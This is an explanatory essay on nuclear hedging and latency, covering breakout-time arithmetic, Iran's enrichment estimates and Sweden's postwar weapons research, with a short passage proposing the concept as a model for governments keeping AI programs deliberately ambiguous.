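# Nuclear hedging and latent capability as a model for deliberately ambiguous AI programs

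## What is nuclear hedging, and how does it differ from a weapons program?

Nuclear hedging is a national strategy of staying fairly close to being able to build nuclear weapons without deciding, or without admitting a decision, to build them. A hedging state acquires the materials, plants and skills needed for a bomb, usually within a civilian energy or research program, but stops before building one. It may stay at that point for decades or turn back. By political scientist Vipin Narang's count, at least 29 states have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 have specifically tried to build them, and 10 have succeeded (MIT News, 2022, *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*). Many states could go only part of the way because much of the technology also has ordinary civilian uses.

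### The material and the device

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, in practice either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. This material is the hardest ingredient to obtain, and there are two ways to get it.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly in centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon-grade uranium is enriched to around 90 percent. The same kind of machine can produce both, since an operator can feed the enriched product back in to reach a higher grade. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Levite and Dalton 2026), counts enrichment beyond 20 percent among activities with few legitimate peaceful uses.

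Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238, the most common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons. It remains in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone dissolves the fuel and chemically extracts the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to make fresh reactor fuel, but the plutonium they separate could also be used in a weapon.

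Weaponization is the separate step of turning fissile material into a usable explosive device. Engineers have to cast the metal into a core and build a package around it that sets off the chain reaction at the right moment. They can rehearse much of this without fissile material, for instance in a "cold" test, which produces no nuclear yield. A state that wants a usable arsenal also needs missiles or aircraft to carry the device, and armed forces with the training and procedures to handle it. These elements can develop at different rates. Levite and Dalton point out that one state may hold near-weapon-grade uranium but be behind on the warhead, while another has done the warhead work but lacks the material.

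### What the treaty and the inspectors cover

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Spring, 2006) summarises Article IV as giving all parties a right to develop, research, produce and use nuclear energy. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the "Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy" Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) treats the scope of the right as unsettled. In practice, a party may enrich and reprocess for peaceful purposes if it accepts inspection.

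The treaty does not define "manufacture". According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators understood that a state could therefore come very close to a weapon and still comply. The negotiators left the gap because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they kept some way back to it in an emergency. A party may withdraw on national security grounds with ninety days' notice, and it could then make weapons with the plants and material it had lawfully built up. How far a state can go before it breaks the treaty is still unsettled. Levite and Dalton think a state with finished cores and weapon components has arguably gone too far, even if it has not assembled them.

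The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections under a system of checks called safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declare its nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency then verifies that the declaration is correct and complete and that no material is going to weapons. Routine inspections under such an agreement are limited to the points in a facility through which nuclear material is expected to flow, according to the *IAEA Safeguards Overview*. Many states have therefore also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

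The resulting assurance varies from state to state. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force that year, and 137 of them also had additional protocols. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, which is a narrower assurance but not an accusation of wrongdoing.

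A more important limit for hedging is that safeguards cover only nuclear material and the activities around it. The agency has no routine mandate to investigate warhead design, delivery systems or military planning. Levite and Dalton draw the uncomfortable conclusion that a state can use the inspectors to document authoritatively how much enriched uranium it has lawfully accumulated.

### Latency, hedging and opacity

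Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons without having built them. A country with a large enough nuclear industry will have some latency whatever its government wants. Japan, for example, has had the means to separate plutonium since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop weapons within months. They use the word more narrowly, for capability that a state has accumulated with no plan for a weapons option. The wider sense is easier to apply because it relies on things outsiders can see, such as a reprocessing plant, and doesn't require them to establish that no plan exists.

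Under a policy of opacity, a state that has nuclear weapons, or is widely believed abroad to have them, will neither confirm nor deny it. Israel is one such state. American intelligence judged as early as 1968 that Israel could assemble weapons very quickly, and Israeli governments have remained deliberately ambiguous since.

A threshold state is so close to a weapon that the main remaining barrier is political. Levite and Dalton estimate that such a state could build its first explosive device roughly three to six months after deciding to, and they place Iran in this category before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. India remained at the threshold for longer. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and probably did not start making weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

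Nuclear hedging is a national strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" for acquiring nuclear weapons relatively quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technical capacity. In its most advanced form, the state has plants for enrichment or plutonium separation, and the scientists and engineers to package the product into an explosive charge. This standard definition comes from Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03) and is quoted in full in Bowen and Moran's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014). Levite wanted to explain why the dozens of nuclear powers forecast in the 1960s had never appeared. Part of his answer was that many states had settled on a strategy between pursuing weapons and abandoning the effort.

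The words "at least appearing to maintain" in this definition mean that a state can be hedging even if its option is weaker than it looks, because much of the benefit comes from what others believe. Levite thought the strategy's greatest appeal was that it could deter possible aggressors and provide leverage, particularly over the United States. The definition also calls hedging a "strategy", which implies that somebody chose it. Bowen and Moran describe hedging as "nuclear latency with intent", but this is hard to apply because governments seldom announce their intent.

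Analysts disagree about whether Japan is hedging. Levite called it the most salient example of hedging to date. Llewelyn Hughes, cited by Bowen and Moran, took a more benign view of the same plants and plutonium. He argues that Japanese policy-makers have made sure the formal barriers to a weapon can be overcome, but have not adopted hedging as a national strategy. Writing with Dalton in 2026, Levite was more guarded and found little public evidence that Japan had active plans for a weapons option.

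### Hedgers and pursuers

Narang has done the most to distinguish hedging from the pursuit of weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) asked how states seek the bomb, where most scholars had asked why, and named four strategies. Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) divides one of them, hedging, into three types. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of the book, lays out the sequence of questions about a state's situation that Narang uses to tell the strategies apart.

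| Strategy | When Narang expects it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | The state faces no acute security threat | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance hedging | It faces an acute threat, but a great power has formally guaranteed its security | Japan, West Germany |
| Hard hedging | It faces an acute threat without a guarantee, and lacks a domestic consensus for the bomb | Sweden, Switzerland |
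| Sprinting | It has the consensus, and outsiders cannot stop it | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India |
| Sheltered pursuit | It has the consensus and is vulnerable, but a major power puts up with the program | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hiding | It has the consensus and is vulnerable, with nobody to shelter it | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

Hedgers differ in what would lead them to build a weapon. A technical hedger's position is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". An insurance hedger would build one under certain conditions, typically if it lost its protector, and lets the protector know this. A hard hedger lacks domestic agreement to build one. Sprinters, sheltered pursuers and hiders all have that agreement and differ in how they deal with opponents. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, another review of the book, reports that of the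 ten states that tried hiding, only South Africa succeeded.

A hedger differs from a state with a weapons program in its political aim. The two may have identical equipment, and Bowen and Moran note that suspicious behaviour such as undeclared facilities, illicit purchases and capacity beyond any civilian need can appear in both. They ask whether outsiders can tell hedging from a deliberately indirect path to the bomb. For North Korea, the case they examine, proof beyond doubt came with its first nuclear test in 2006.

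Narang's scheme has weaknesses. He finds that his model correctly predicts over 85 percent of historical cases, but he developed the theory from those cases, so the figure measures how well the model fits them more than how well it would predict new ones. Switzer objects that a signed security treaty matters less than whether the protected state believes in it, and he regards the theory as a heuristic. States also move between categories, so the types are best read as descriptions of a state at a given time. The table lists India as a sprinter, for example, but it first spent well over a decade at the threshold.

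### Three things a state can keep unreadable

People who call a nuclear program ambiguous may mean that they cannot tell what the state possesses, what its work is for, or whether it has decided to build a weapon. In practice, one of these questions can be answered while the others remain open, and answering each takes different evidence.

Whether a state has a nuclear weapon is a physical question. Israel keeps the answer ambiguous by refusing to say, but inspectors with full access, or a well-placed defector, could in principle settle it. In some cases, though, the answer also depends on what counts as having a weapon. Pakistan in the early 1990s reportedly stored its fissile cores, warheads and delivery vehicles separately, and Levite and Dalton estimate that a state in this position needs only hours or days to assemble a bomb.

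Other countries can know what nuclear material a state has without knowing what it is for. Japan lets inspectors account for its plutonium, but scholars still disagree about the purpose of its fuel cycle. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 percent. The IAEA reported the stockpile and Iranian officials maintained that it was legal, but the measurements could not establish why Iran wanted it. A state can also arrange its work so that its peaceful explanation is true for the time being. George Quester, whom Bowen and Moran cite as one of the first to describe the problem, observed in 1972 that a government might accumulate plutonium before designing any bomb, and could then honestly deny that "work on bombs" was under way. Still, there is often evidence of purpose in documents or in a mismatch between a plant's size and civilian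 demand for its product.

The decision to build weapons is harder to detect. In February 2011 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that Iran was keeping the option of nuclear weapons open, and added: "We do not know, however, if Iran will eventually decide to build nuclear weapons." Iran's leaders might have made the decision and hidden it, in which case better intelligence could have found it. Or they might not have decided yet, so there was no decision for any intelligence service to find. A state that has built the option but hasn't decided whether to use it is an undecided hedger. Narang similarly describes hedgers as the states "that don't know if they want it yet".

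It is uncertain how common hedging is, but analysts have probably underestimated it. Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that both intelligence estimates and academic studies have ascribed an intent to acquire weapons where there was little or no such desire. Bowen and Moran describe Iran's course as "hedging by default" as much as "hedging by design", because its quarrelling factions could all accept an advanced program that stopped short of weapons. If they are right, some hedging may not be deliberate enough to call a strategy.

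A government could conceivably adopt the same posture with advanced AI. It would build up AI latency, meaning the ability to reach a specified, restricted AI capability quickly, without having done so. It would also leave other governments unsure whether it had already reached that capability, what its research was for, or whether it meant to go further. A nuclear hedger stops short of a limit that the NPT sets, though vaguely, whereas no binding international ban on frontier AI development exists. A claim that a state is "breaking out" into prohibited AI work therefore needs to specify which rule, actual or proposed, would prohibit it. Whether the posture makes sense depends on what the latent capability would consist of, how long the last step would take, and whether a state would gain anything by keeping others guessing.

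## How is nuclear latency measured, and how is breakout time calculated?

Latency is a capability, so outsiders can try to measure it. Political scientists mostly score countries, because they want to compare many of them over many decades. Governments tend to worry about one country at a time and want to know its breakout time, which is the time it would need to go from deciding to make a bomb to having enough weapon-grade material for one. That estimate rests on fairly simple arithmetic about uranium enrichment.

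### Scoring countries

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach measure nuclear latency by counting enrichment and reprocessing plants. Their Nuclear Latency dataset (2015) covers plants that countries began to build between 1939 and 2012. They searched the records of the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and only 10 of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. An online edition of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, has 253 plants, and Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 countries using much the same test.

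In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach treat a country as latent if it has at least one such plant in operation. This rule is lenient. About 40 percent of the plants are laboratory-scale, and Yugoslavia qualifies even though its plants could produce only small amounts of plutonium. But the dataset records each plant's size, dates and purpose, so researchers can apply a stricter rule.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006) counts general industrial ingredients instead. It scores 192 countries out of seven for the years up to 2002. A country gets one point each for having uranium, making steel or aluminium, making nitric or sulfuric acid, making nitrogen fertiliser, building vehicles and radios or televisions, having three years' experience of running a reactor, and being able to generate about 200 megawatts of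 electricity. Some of these are proxies for things that nobody can count directly. Vehicle and radio factories, for example, stand in for specialists in explosives and electronics.

The two methods give very different results for North Korea. Fuhrmann and Tkach include it because it had built plants that could supply material for bombs. On the Jo and Gartzke index for 2001, it received only four of seven points because it was scored as lacking chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists. Sagan (2010) pointed out in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that Trinidad and Tobago, which lacked only uranium and reactor experience, ranked higher. North Korea had already separated plutonium by 2001, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. The index also overstated Colombia's latency, giving it all seven points in 2001 even though it had no plant that could produce fissile material.

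The index still has some merit. Jo and Gartzke wanted to explain why states start weapons programs, and an enrichment plant is often a result of such a program. About 60 percent of the plants that Fuhrmann and Tkach found had military uses. Using plants to predict weapons programs would therefore be partly circular, whereas states usually have steel and electricity before they start a program. Sagan objects that this kind of index measures "nuclear self-sufficiency", or whether a state could eventually build a bomb without outside help. He uses latency to mean how quickly a state could build one from its current position, which depends most on fissile material.

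Both methods also leave the researcher to decide how much each item should count. Jo and Gartzke give a fertiliser industry the same weight as three years of running a reactor. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, estimate the weights from the data, using a technique that psychologists developed for marking exams. The model treats nuclear activities as exam questions and each country's nuclear proficiency as an ability that nobody observes directly. In the standard form of such a model,

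Pr(country i carries out activity j) = Φ(bⱼθᵢ − aⱼ)

where θᵢ is the country's proficiency, aⱼ is the difficulty of the activity, and bⱼ is how sharply the activity separates proficient countries from the rest. Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An activity that proficient and unproficient countries carry out about equally often gets a small b and barely affects the result. The method also gives a margin of error for each estimate, which a simple count cannot.

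*Almost Nuclear*, Martinec's student presentation on this research, reports that reprocessing and nuclear power plants are relatively noisy indicators of proficiency in the model. If that is right, ν-CLEAR gives less weight to reprocessing plants, one of the two kinds of plant on which Fuhrmann and Tkach base their whole definition. Martinec also notes that the model does not explicitly allow for change over time or for one activity depending on another. This is a limitation because a state cannot reprocess spent fuel until someone has run a reactor.

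Published counts of latent states range from 5 to 69, depending on whether only large production plants qualify or any civil nuclear program does. People have also made the higher figures sound more alarming as they repeated them. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that by some estimates 40 countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, and that good intentions were the main safeguard "if they have the required fissile material". Sagan found that Greenpeace had turned this into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build the bomb in several months.

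### Separative work

Breakout time depends on how much enrichment a state still has to do and how fast it can do it. An enrichment plant splits uranium, called the feed, into a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and a waste stream, called the tails, with a lower concentration. Engineers measure the effort this takes in separative work units (SWU). It depends only on the quantities and concentrations of the feed, product and tails, not on the type of machine used.

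The calculation uses a value function. For uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235, the standard form is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

This is zero when the two isotopes are present in equal amounts, and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed at concentration f into P kilograms of product at concentration p and T kilograms of tails at concentration t. Since no uranium disappears, F = P(p − t)/(f − t) and T = F − P. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

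SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent, requires about 218 kilograms of feed and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, and the separative work comes to about 193 SWU.

If the operator instead starts from uranium at 60 percent and accepts tails of 20 percent, one kilogram of product needs only 1.75 kilograms of feed. The work is 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081), or about 2.2 SWU.

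These figures are not strictly comparable, because tails of 20 percent still contain a good deal of uranium-235, which an operator in a hurry gives up to save work. A fairer comparison includes the work of making the 60 percent feed. Producing 1.75 kilograms of it from natural uranium takes about 219 SWU, so the last step accounts for about 1 percent of the total.

The next table tracks the 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 that end up in one kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, with the tails kept at 0.3 percent throughout.

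| Enrichment | Uranium containing 0.9 kg of uranium-235 | Work to make it from natural uranium | Share of the work to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 kg | 130 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 4.5 kg | 172 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Producing ordinary reactor fuel takes two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium, because most of the work goes into removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 is removed early. In natural uranium, 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 are mixed with about 126 kilograms of uranium-238. At 60 percent enrichment, the same amount of uranium-235 is mixed with only 0.6 kilograms of uranium-238. The enrichment percentage is therefore a poor guide to how close a state is to weapons-grade material. At 60 percent, almost all of the work needed to reach 90 percent is done, even though 60 is only two-thirds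 of 90.

### Significant quantities and Iran's stockpile

To turn this into a breakout time, an analyst has to decide how much material a bomb requires. Analysts usually use the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. The agency uses this figure to plan inspections, not to specify how much a particular weapon would need.

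About 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Making that much takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 62 SWU from a 60 percent stock with 20 percent tails. A hypothetical plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about thirteen months in the first case and four or five days in the second. Real estimates are longer because operators lose time to preparation and breakdowns. Still, the starting stock can matter more than the size of the plant.

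Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the last IAEA report before November 2025, cited in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said it could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran decided to weaponize, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. If Iran enriched the whole stock to 90 percent, with tails of 20 percent, the uranium-235 left in the tails would reduce the total to nearer 9 significant quantities.

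The IAEA counts uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched, so Iran already held more than ten significant quantities without further enrichment. Breakout estimates conventionally assume enrichment to 90 percent, although the IAEA's unit doesn't require it.

### How the estimates for Iran moved

The United States estimated Iran's breakout time under the 2015 nuclear deal at about a year. The deal limited how much enriched uranium Iran could hold, how highly it could enrich it, and how many centrifuges it could run. Each limit affected one part of the calculation, and together they left Iran with most of the separative work still to do.

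The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. By mid-2022 the American envoy Robert Malley was warning that Iran could make enough fuel for a bomb "before we could know it, let alone stop it". *Iran on Nuclear Brink* (2022), which quotes him, predicted that a return to the deal would restore only about six months of breakout time. This is probably because Iran's engineers would still know how to build and run better centrifuges, even if Iran shipped out or diluted its uranium.

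In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said that "one or two weeks is probably what the realistic breakout time is". JINSA, a Washington advocacy group that favours a hard line on Iran, quotes Blinken's estimate in *Blocking the Breakout* (2024). Estimates stayed about the same until the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025.

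The breakout estimate hardly changed between Kahl's statement and Blinken's, though Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium kept growing. Once the first bomb's worth needs only a few dozen SWU, more feed makes little difference to when it is ready. More feed does increase the number of bombs' worth Iran could enrich soon afterward, so a government that tracked only breakout time would have missed most of what changed after 2022. JINSA therefore also estimated how many bombs' worth Iran could enrich within one month and within three.

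Malley's remark is about detection as much as enrichment. If breakout takes a year, inspectors have many chances to detect it and diplomats have many months to respond. A state that needs only one or two weeks might finish between inspections. Losing a few weeks therefore matters far more when breakout time is already short.

### Weaponization and hidden plants

Breakout time covers the production of fissile material but not weaponization. How much this omission matters was central to a dispute over where to draw a red line for Iran. Barack Obama's line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Benjamin Netanyahu's was the capability to build one. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) traces the difference to an unstated technical assumption. Netanyahu's line rests on the assumption that a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is essentially equivalent to a bomb,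 because a state would not need to test its device. Obama's line makes sense only if a state with that much uranium still has a good deal of work to do before it has a bomb.

Watching material makes sense partly for practical reasons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and outsiders can bomb an enrichment plant, but warhead design can go on in ordinary offices and laboratories. A state may also do that work before or during enrichment, so that weaponization adds little or nothing to the wait. Whether Iran had done so must be judged on separate evidence. Without that evidence, breakout time is best treated as a minimum, because a state cannot have a bomb before it has the material.

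Even the minimum holds only if outsiders know about all the material and plants. A state may prefer sneakout, reaching the same point through undeclared facilities. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 21 built at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant in secret. Sneakout is more worrying at high enrichment because, by the arithmetic above, a state that can divert a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent needs a much smaller hidden plant than one that starts from natural uranium.

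Castanet reported in November 2025 that the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's near-weapon-grade stockpile since the June strikes and had "lost continuity of knowledge" about material at the damaged sites. Any estimate of breakout time therefore required guessing both the size of the stockpile and Iran's capacity to enrich it. The strikes may well have increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they also removed the information needed to estimate by how much.

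### Competence

An estimate in SWU assumes that the plant works and its operators are competent. Sagan thinks engineers' timelines generally make too many such assumptions. *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), an influential American study led by Albert Wohlstetter, estimated that a first weapon would take one year for states with access to fissile material, four years for states with only a reactor, and at least six for all others. Its figures came from American experience, and so assumed American levels of organisation and urgency. A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues divided the work of building a first uranium weapon into 196 tasks and estimated that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need 216 weeks, or about four years.

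Sagan notes that Harney's figures could be too low or too high. A badly run program would take longer than modelled, while a state willing to skip American standards of testing and safety might be much quicker. Breakout time also depends on what the state is trying to build. Outsiders often estimated that Japan would need six months to a year, but an internal Japanese government study reportedly put it at three to five years, because it assumed a miniaturised warhead on a missile and the supporting facilities. Anyone estimating AI breakout time would also have to choose an end point. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is likely to be "a chimera", since states that start from the same technical position will take different lengths of time.

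Jacques Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that the success and speed of a nuclear weapons project depend mainly on how well it is managed. He compares the 17 projects that he judges had a firm political commitment to build a bomb. All those begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since, three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about seventeen years. If technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have been quicker, because much of the science was public by then and suppliers were selling sensitive equipment on the black market.

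Hymans's explanation is that the early projects mostly took place in states whose institutions protected scientists from political interference. Many later ones belonged to personal regimes whose leaders meddled in technical decisions and promoted loyalists. Iraq, for example, spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. China succeeded even though Mao's government showed little bureaucratic restraint, which Hymans credits to a project director who deferred to the experts and shielded them.

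This evidence calls for caution, because seventeen cases are few and the later projects also faced tighter export controls. Hymans replies that these controls were feeble until the 1990s and that the slowdown began well before then. North Korea also fits his description of a personal regime and got the bomb anyway. Sagan stresses that inspectors after the 1991 war found Iraq much closer to a weapon than the CIA had believed, while Hymans thinks that even the IAEA's later estimate, a first bomb in 1994 at the earliest, overstated Iraq's progress.

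The seventeen-year average also covers whole projects, and much of that time went into obtaining fissile material, so it is a poor guide to how long a state that already has the material would take. By 2024 Iran had shown that it could enrich to 60 percent, so poor management was no longer much of a reason to expect slow enrichment. It was still a possible reason to expect slow or faulty weaponization, which breakout time omits.

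### The same number for different intentions

None of these measures can establish that a state intends to build a bomb, even when its breakout time is falling. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes how Iran visibly improved its ability to make weapon-grade uranium while its officials publicly praised the power of being at the threshold. A state that wants others to notice its capability has a motive to shorten its breakout time whether or not it plans to build a bomb.

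Wohlstetter's 1977 list suggests how far a country's ability to build a weapon can differ from its intention to build one. Of the nine countries it placed within a year of a weapon (Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden), only South Africa built one. The study put Israel in the slower group, four years away, although Jo and Gartzke date Israel's ability to assemble a weapon to 1966.

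## How did Sweden keep a weapons option inside defensive research?

Sweden spent more than twenty years preparing to build a nuclear weapon, but had given up the idea by 1977, when Wohlstetter's study placed it within a year of having one. From 1958, it did much of this work under the heading of research into protection against nuclear attack. The fullest account of the military side is *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), by the historian Thomas Jonter, which is based on the declassified files of the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA). The Swedish nuclear inspectorate paid for the study to show the IAEA that all such work had stopped.

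FOA was founded four months before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Eleven days after the bombing, the Supreme Commander's representative asked it to report what was known about the atomic bomb. FOA's main task was to find out how Sweden could protect itself, but from the start it also looked into whether Sweden could make such a weapon. By the summer of 1946, 27 researchers in its physics department and 27 outsiders were working on the subject.

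### Plutonium as a by-product

In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a side effect. The United States had done the reverse, building reactors to make plutonium for bombs and getting civilian nuclear energy as a spin-off.

In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi (AE), to develop civilian nuclear energy, and kept four-sevenths of the shares. Two years later AE and FOA agreed to work in "close and confidential collaboration". Jonter's companion study, *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, describes how they divided the work. FOA took charge of the explosive device and its effects. AE was to plan the production of weapons-grade plutonium, make the reactor fuel, build a reprocessing plant, and find a supply of heavy water that no foreign government had a right to inspect.

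Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, so its owner does not need an enrichment plant. This suited Sweden, which had large but low-grade uranium deposits and did not expect the United States to sell it enriched fuel. The same reactor can also produce weapons-grade plutonium if its operators change the fuel often. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and FOA wanted it to make up no more than 2 percent of the plutonium in a weapon.

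FOA carried out five main studies of what a Swedish bomb would require, in 1948, 1953, 1955, 1957 and 1965. The 1955 study described a weapon of about 100 kilograms containing 6 kilograms of plutonium. Making three a year would require an investment of 250 million kronor and running costs of 30 million a year. FOA expected to need eight to ten years, or perhaps two fewer if it hurried.

Jonter dates Sweden's latent capability from this study, two years earlier than the political scientist Stephen Meyer did. Meyer's test requires only that a state be able to start a program that would yield about one device a year, and it allows a state with no nuclear infrastructure up to six years to produce the first. Sweden met this test in 1955 but was still a long way from a bomb.

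### Freedom of action

Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed these plans until 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons. The Conservatives supported him. The governing Social Democrats split, and their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the bomb's strongest opponent. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first supported building it.

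*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Erlander kept his party together. In February 1956 he proposed to the party board that Sweden put off the decision. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements, and that a Swedish decision to build would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The delay would also give opponents time to campaign and to work for disarmament abroad, and supporters time to make technical preparations. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left the meeting in protest, but the board agreed to wait until 1958.

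This policy came to be known as "freedom of action". Sweden would remain able to decide for or against a bomb once the international situation was clearer. To keep that choice open, it had to be able to build a bomb soon enough after the decision for it to matter. Technical work therefore had to continue, although parliament had not approved a weapon and the governing party could not agree on one. In Narang's terms, this disagreement made Sweden a hard hedger. It also determined what Swedish researchers could call their work.

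### The two programs of 1958

In July 1958 FOA completed two research plans, one for each answer that parliament might give.

| | Device program | Protection program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basis for designing and producing a Swedish weapon | Knowledge of an attacker's weapons, so that Sweden could plan its defence |
| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Estimated cost | 120 million kronor | 100 million kronor |
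| Plutonium | 10 kg by 1965 | Some production, not necessarily weapons-grade |
| Intended result | A prototype weapon in 1966 | Advice on strategy, tactics, equipment and fortifications |

The protection program would have cost five-sixths as much as the device program and employed nearly three-quarters as many people. The two programs were so similar because defence against a nuclear weapon requires much of the knowledge needed to design one. To decide how thick a shelter should be, or how far apart to place military units, planners need to know how much blast, heat and radiation to expect. That depends on the size and design of the enemy's weapon and how it is likely to be delivered. Since the nuclear powers kept their designs secret, Swedish researchers had to work out for themselves what was possible.

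The protection and device programs therefore both included theoretical work on how a device explodes, the study of its effects, and a good deal of plutonium chemistry. In the 1960s, under the protection heading, FOA produced plutonium metal about a gram at a time and made and tested conventional explosive charges. FOA said it needed this work to analyse the designs an enemy might use. Only the device program included the later steps, such as experiments with weapons-grade material and preparations for manufacture.

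Parliament approved the protection program. The government's bill ruled out research "aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" without a further decision, but the word "directly" left room for research that could contribute to weapons design indirectly. In December 1959 a Social Democratic committee with members from both sides of the argument admitted that nobody could draw a clear line between protection and design, and recommended a broader definition of protection research. It thought the government could keep full freedom of action until at least 1963.

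The government tried to set a limit. In 1960 it refused FOA 5.6 million kronor for research on the basis for a weapon design. It also issued a directive barring FOA from research directed towards "basic technical and economic information" for making or testing nuclear weapons. Yet that spring and summer AE delivered reports on weapons-grade plutonium that FOA had requested the previous September, including detailed plans and costs for a Swedish plutonium factory.

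The Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind, also kept commissioning weapons studies with FOA's help. The most thorough study, finished in February 1962, estimated that a force of 100 tactical weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor. It recommended that Sweden acquire the capability gradually, taking every preparatory step that shortened the path to a weapon, provided that these steps did not "pre-empt the definitive decision". This is an unusually explicit plan for nuclear hedging. From the financial year 1962/63 the government stopped issuing the directive.

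### Cover or compromise?

The public learned little about this until 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson published a long series in the technical magazine *Ny Teknik*. According to Jonter, Larsson alleged that an inner circle of ministers, officers and researchers had misled parliament, the public and even part of the government. This group had supposedly pushed through design research, plutonium production and the manufacture of weapon components, against parliament's guidelines. Larsson also claimed that the military had steered the civilian program. Part of his evidence was that Sigvard Eklund, the head of research at AE, had produced FOA's secret 1953 study.

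The government responded by appointing Olof Forssberg, head of the defence ministry's legal secretariat, to investigate. In his 1987 report, he rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. He found that FOA had followed its instructions, that the government had known what FOA was doing, and that parliament had accepted some design work even after 1958. But he confirmed that preserving Sweden's freedom to make its own weapons had been "an important secondary motive" until 1968.

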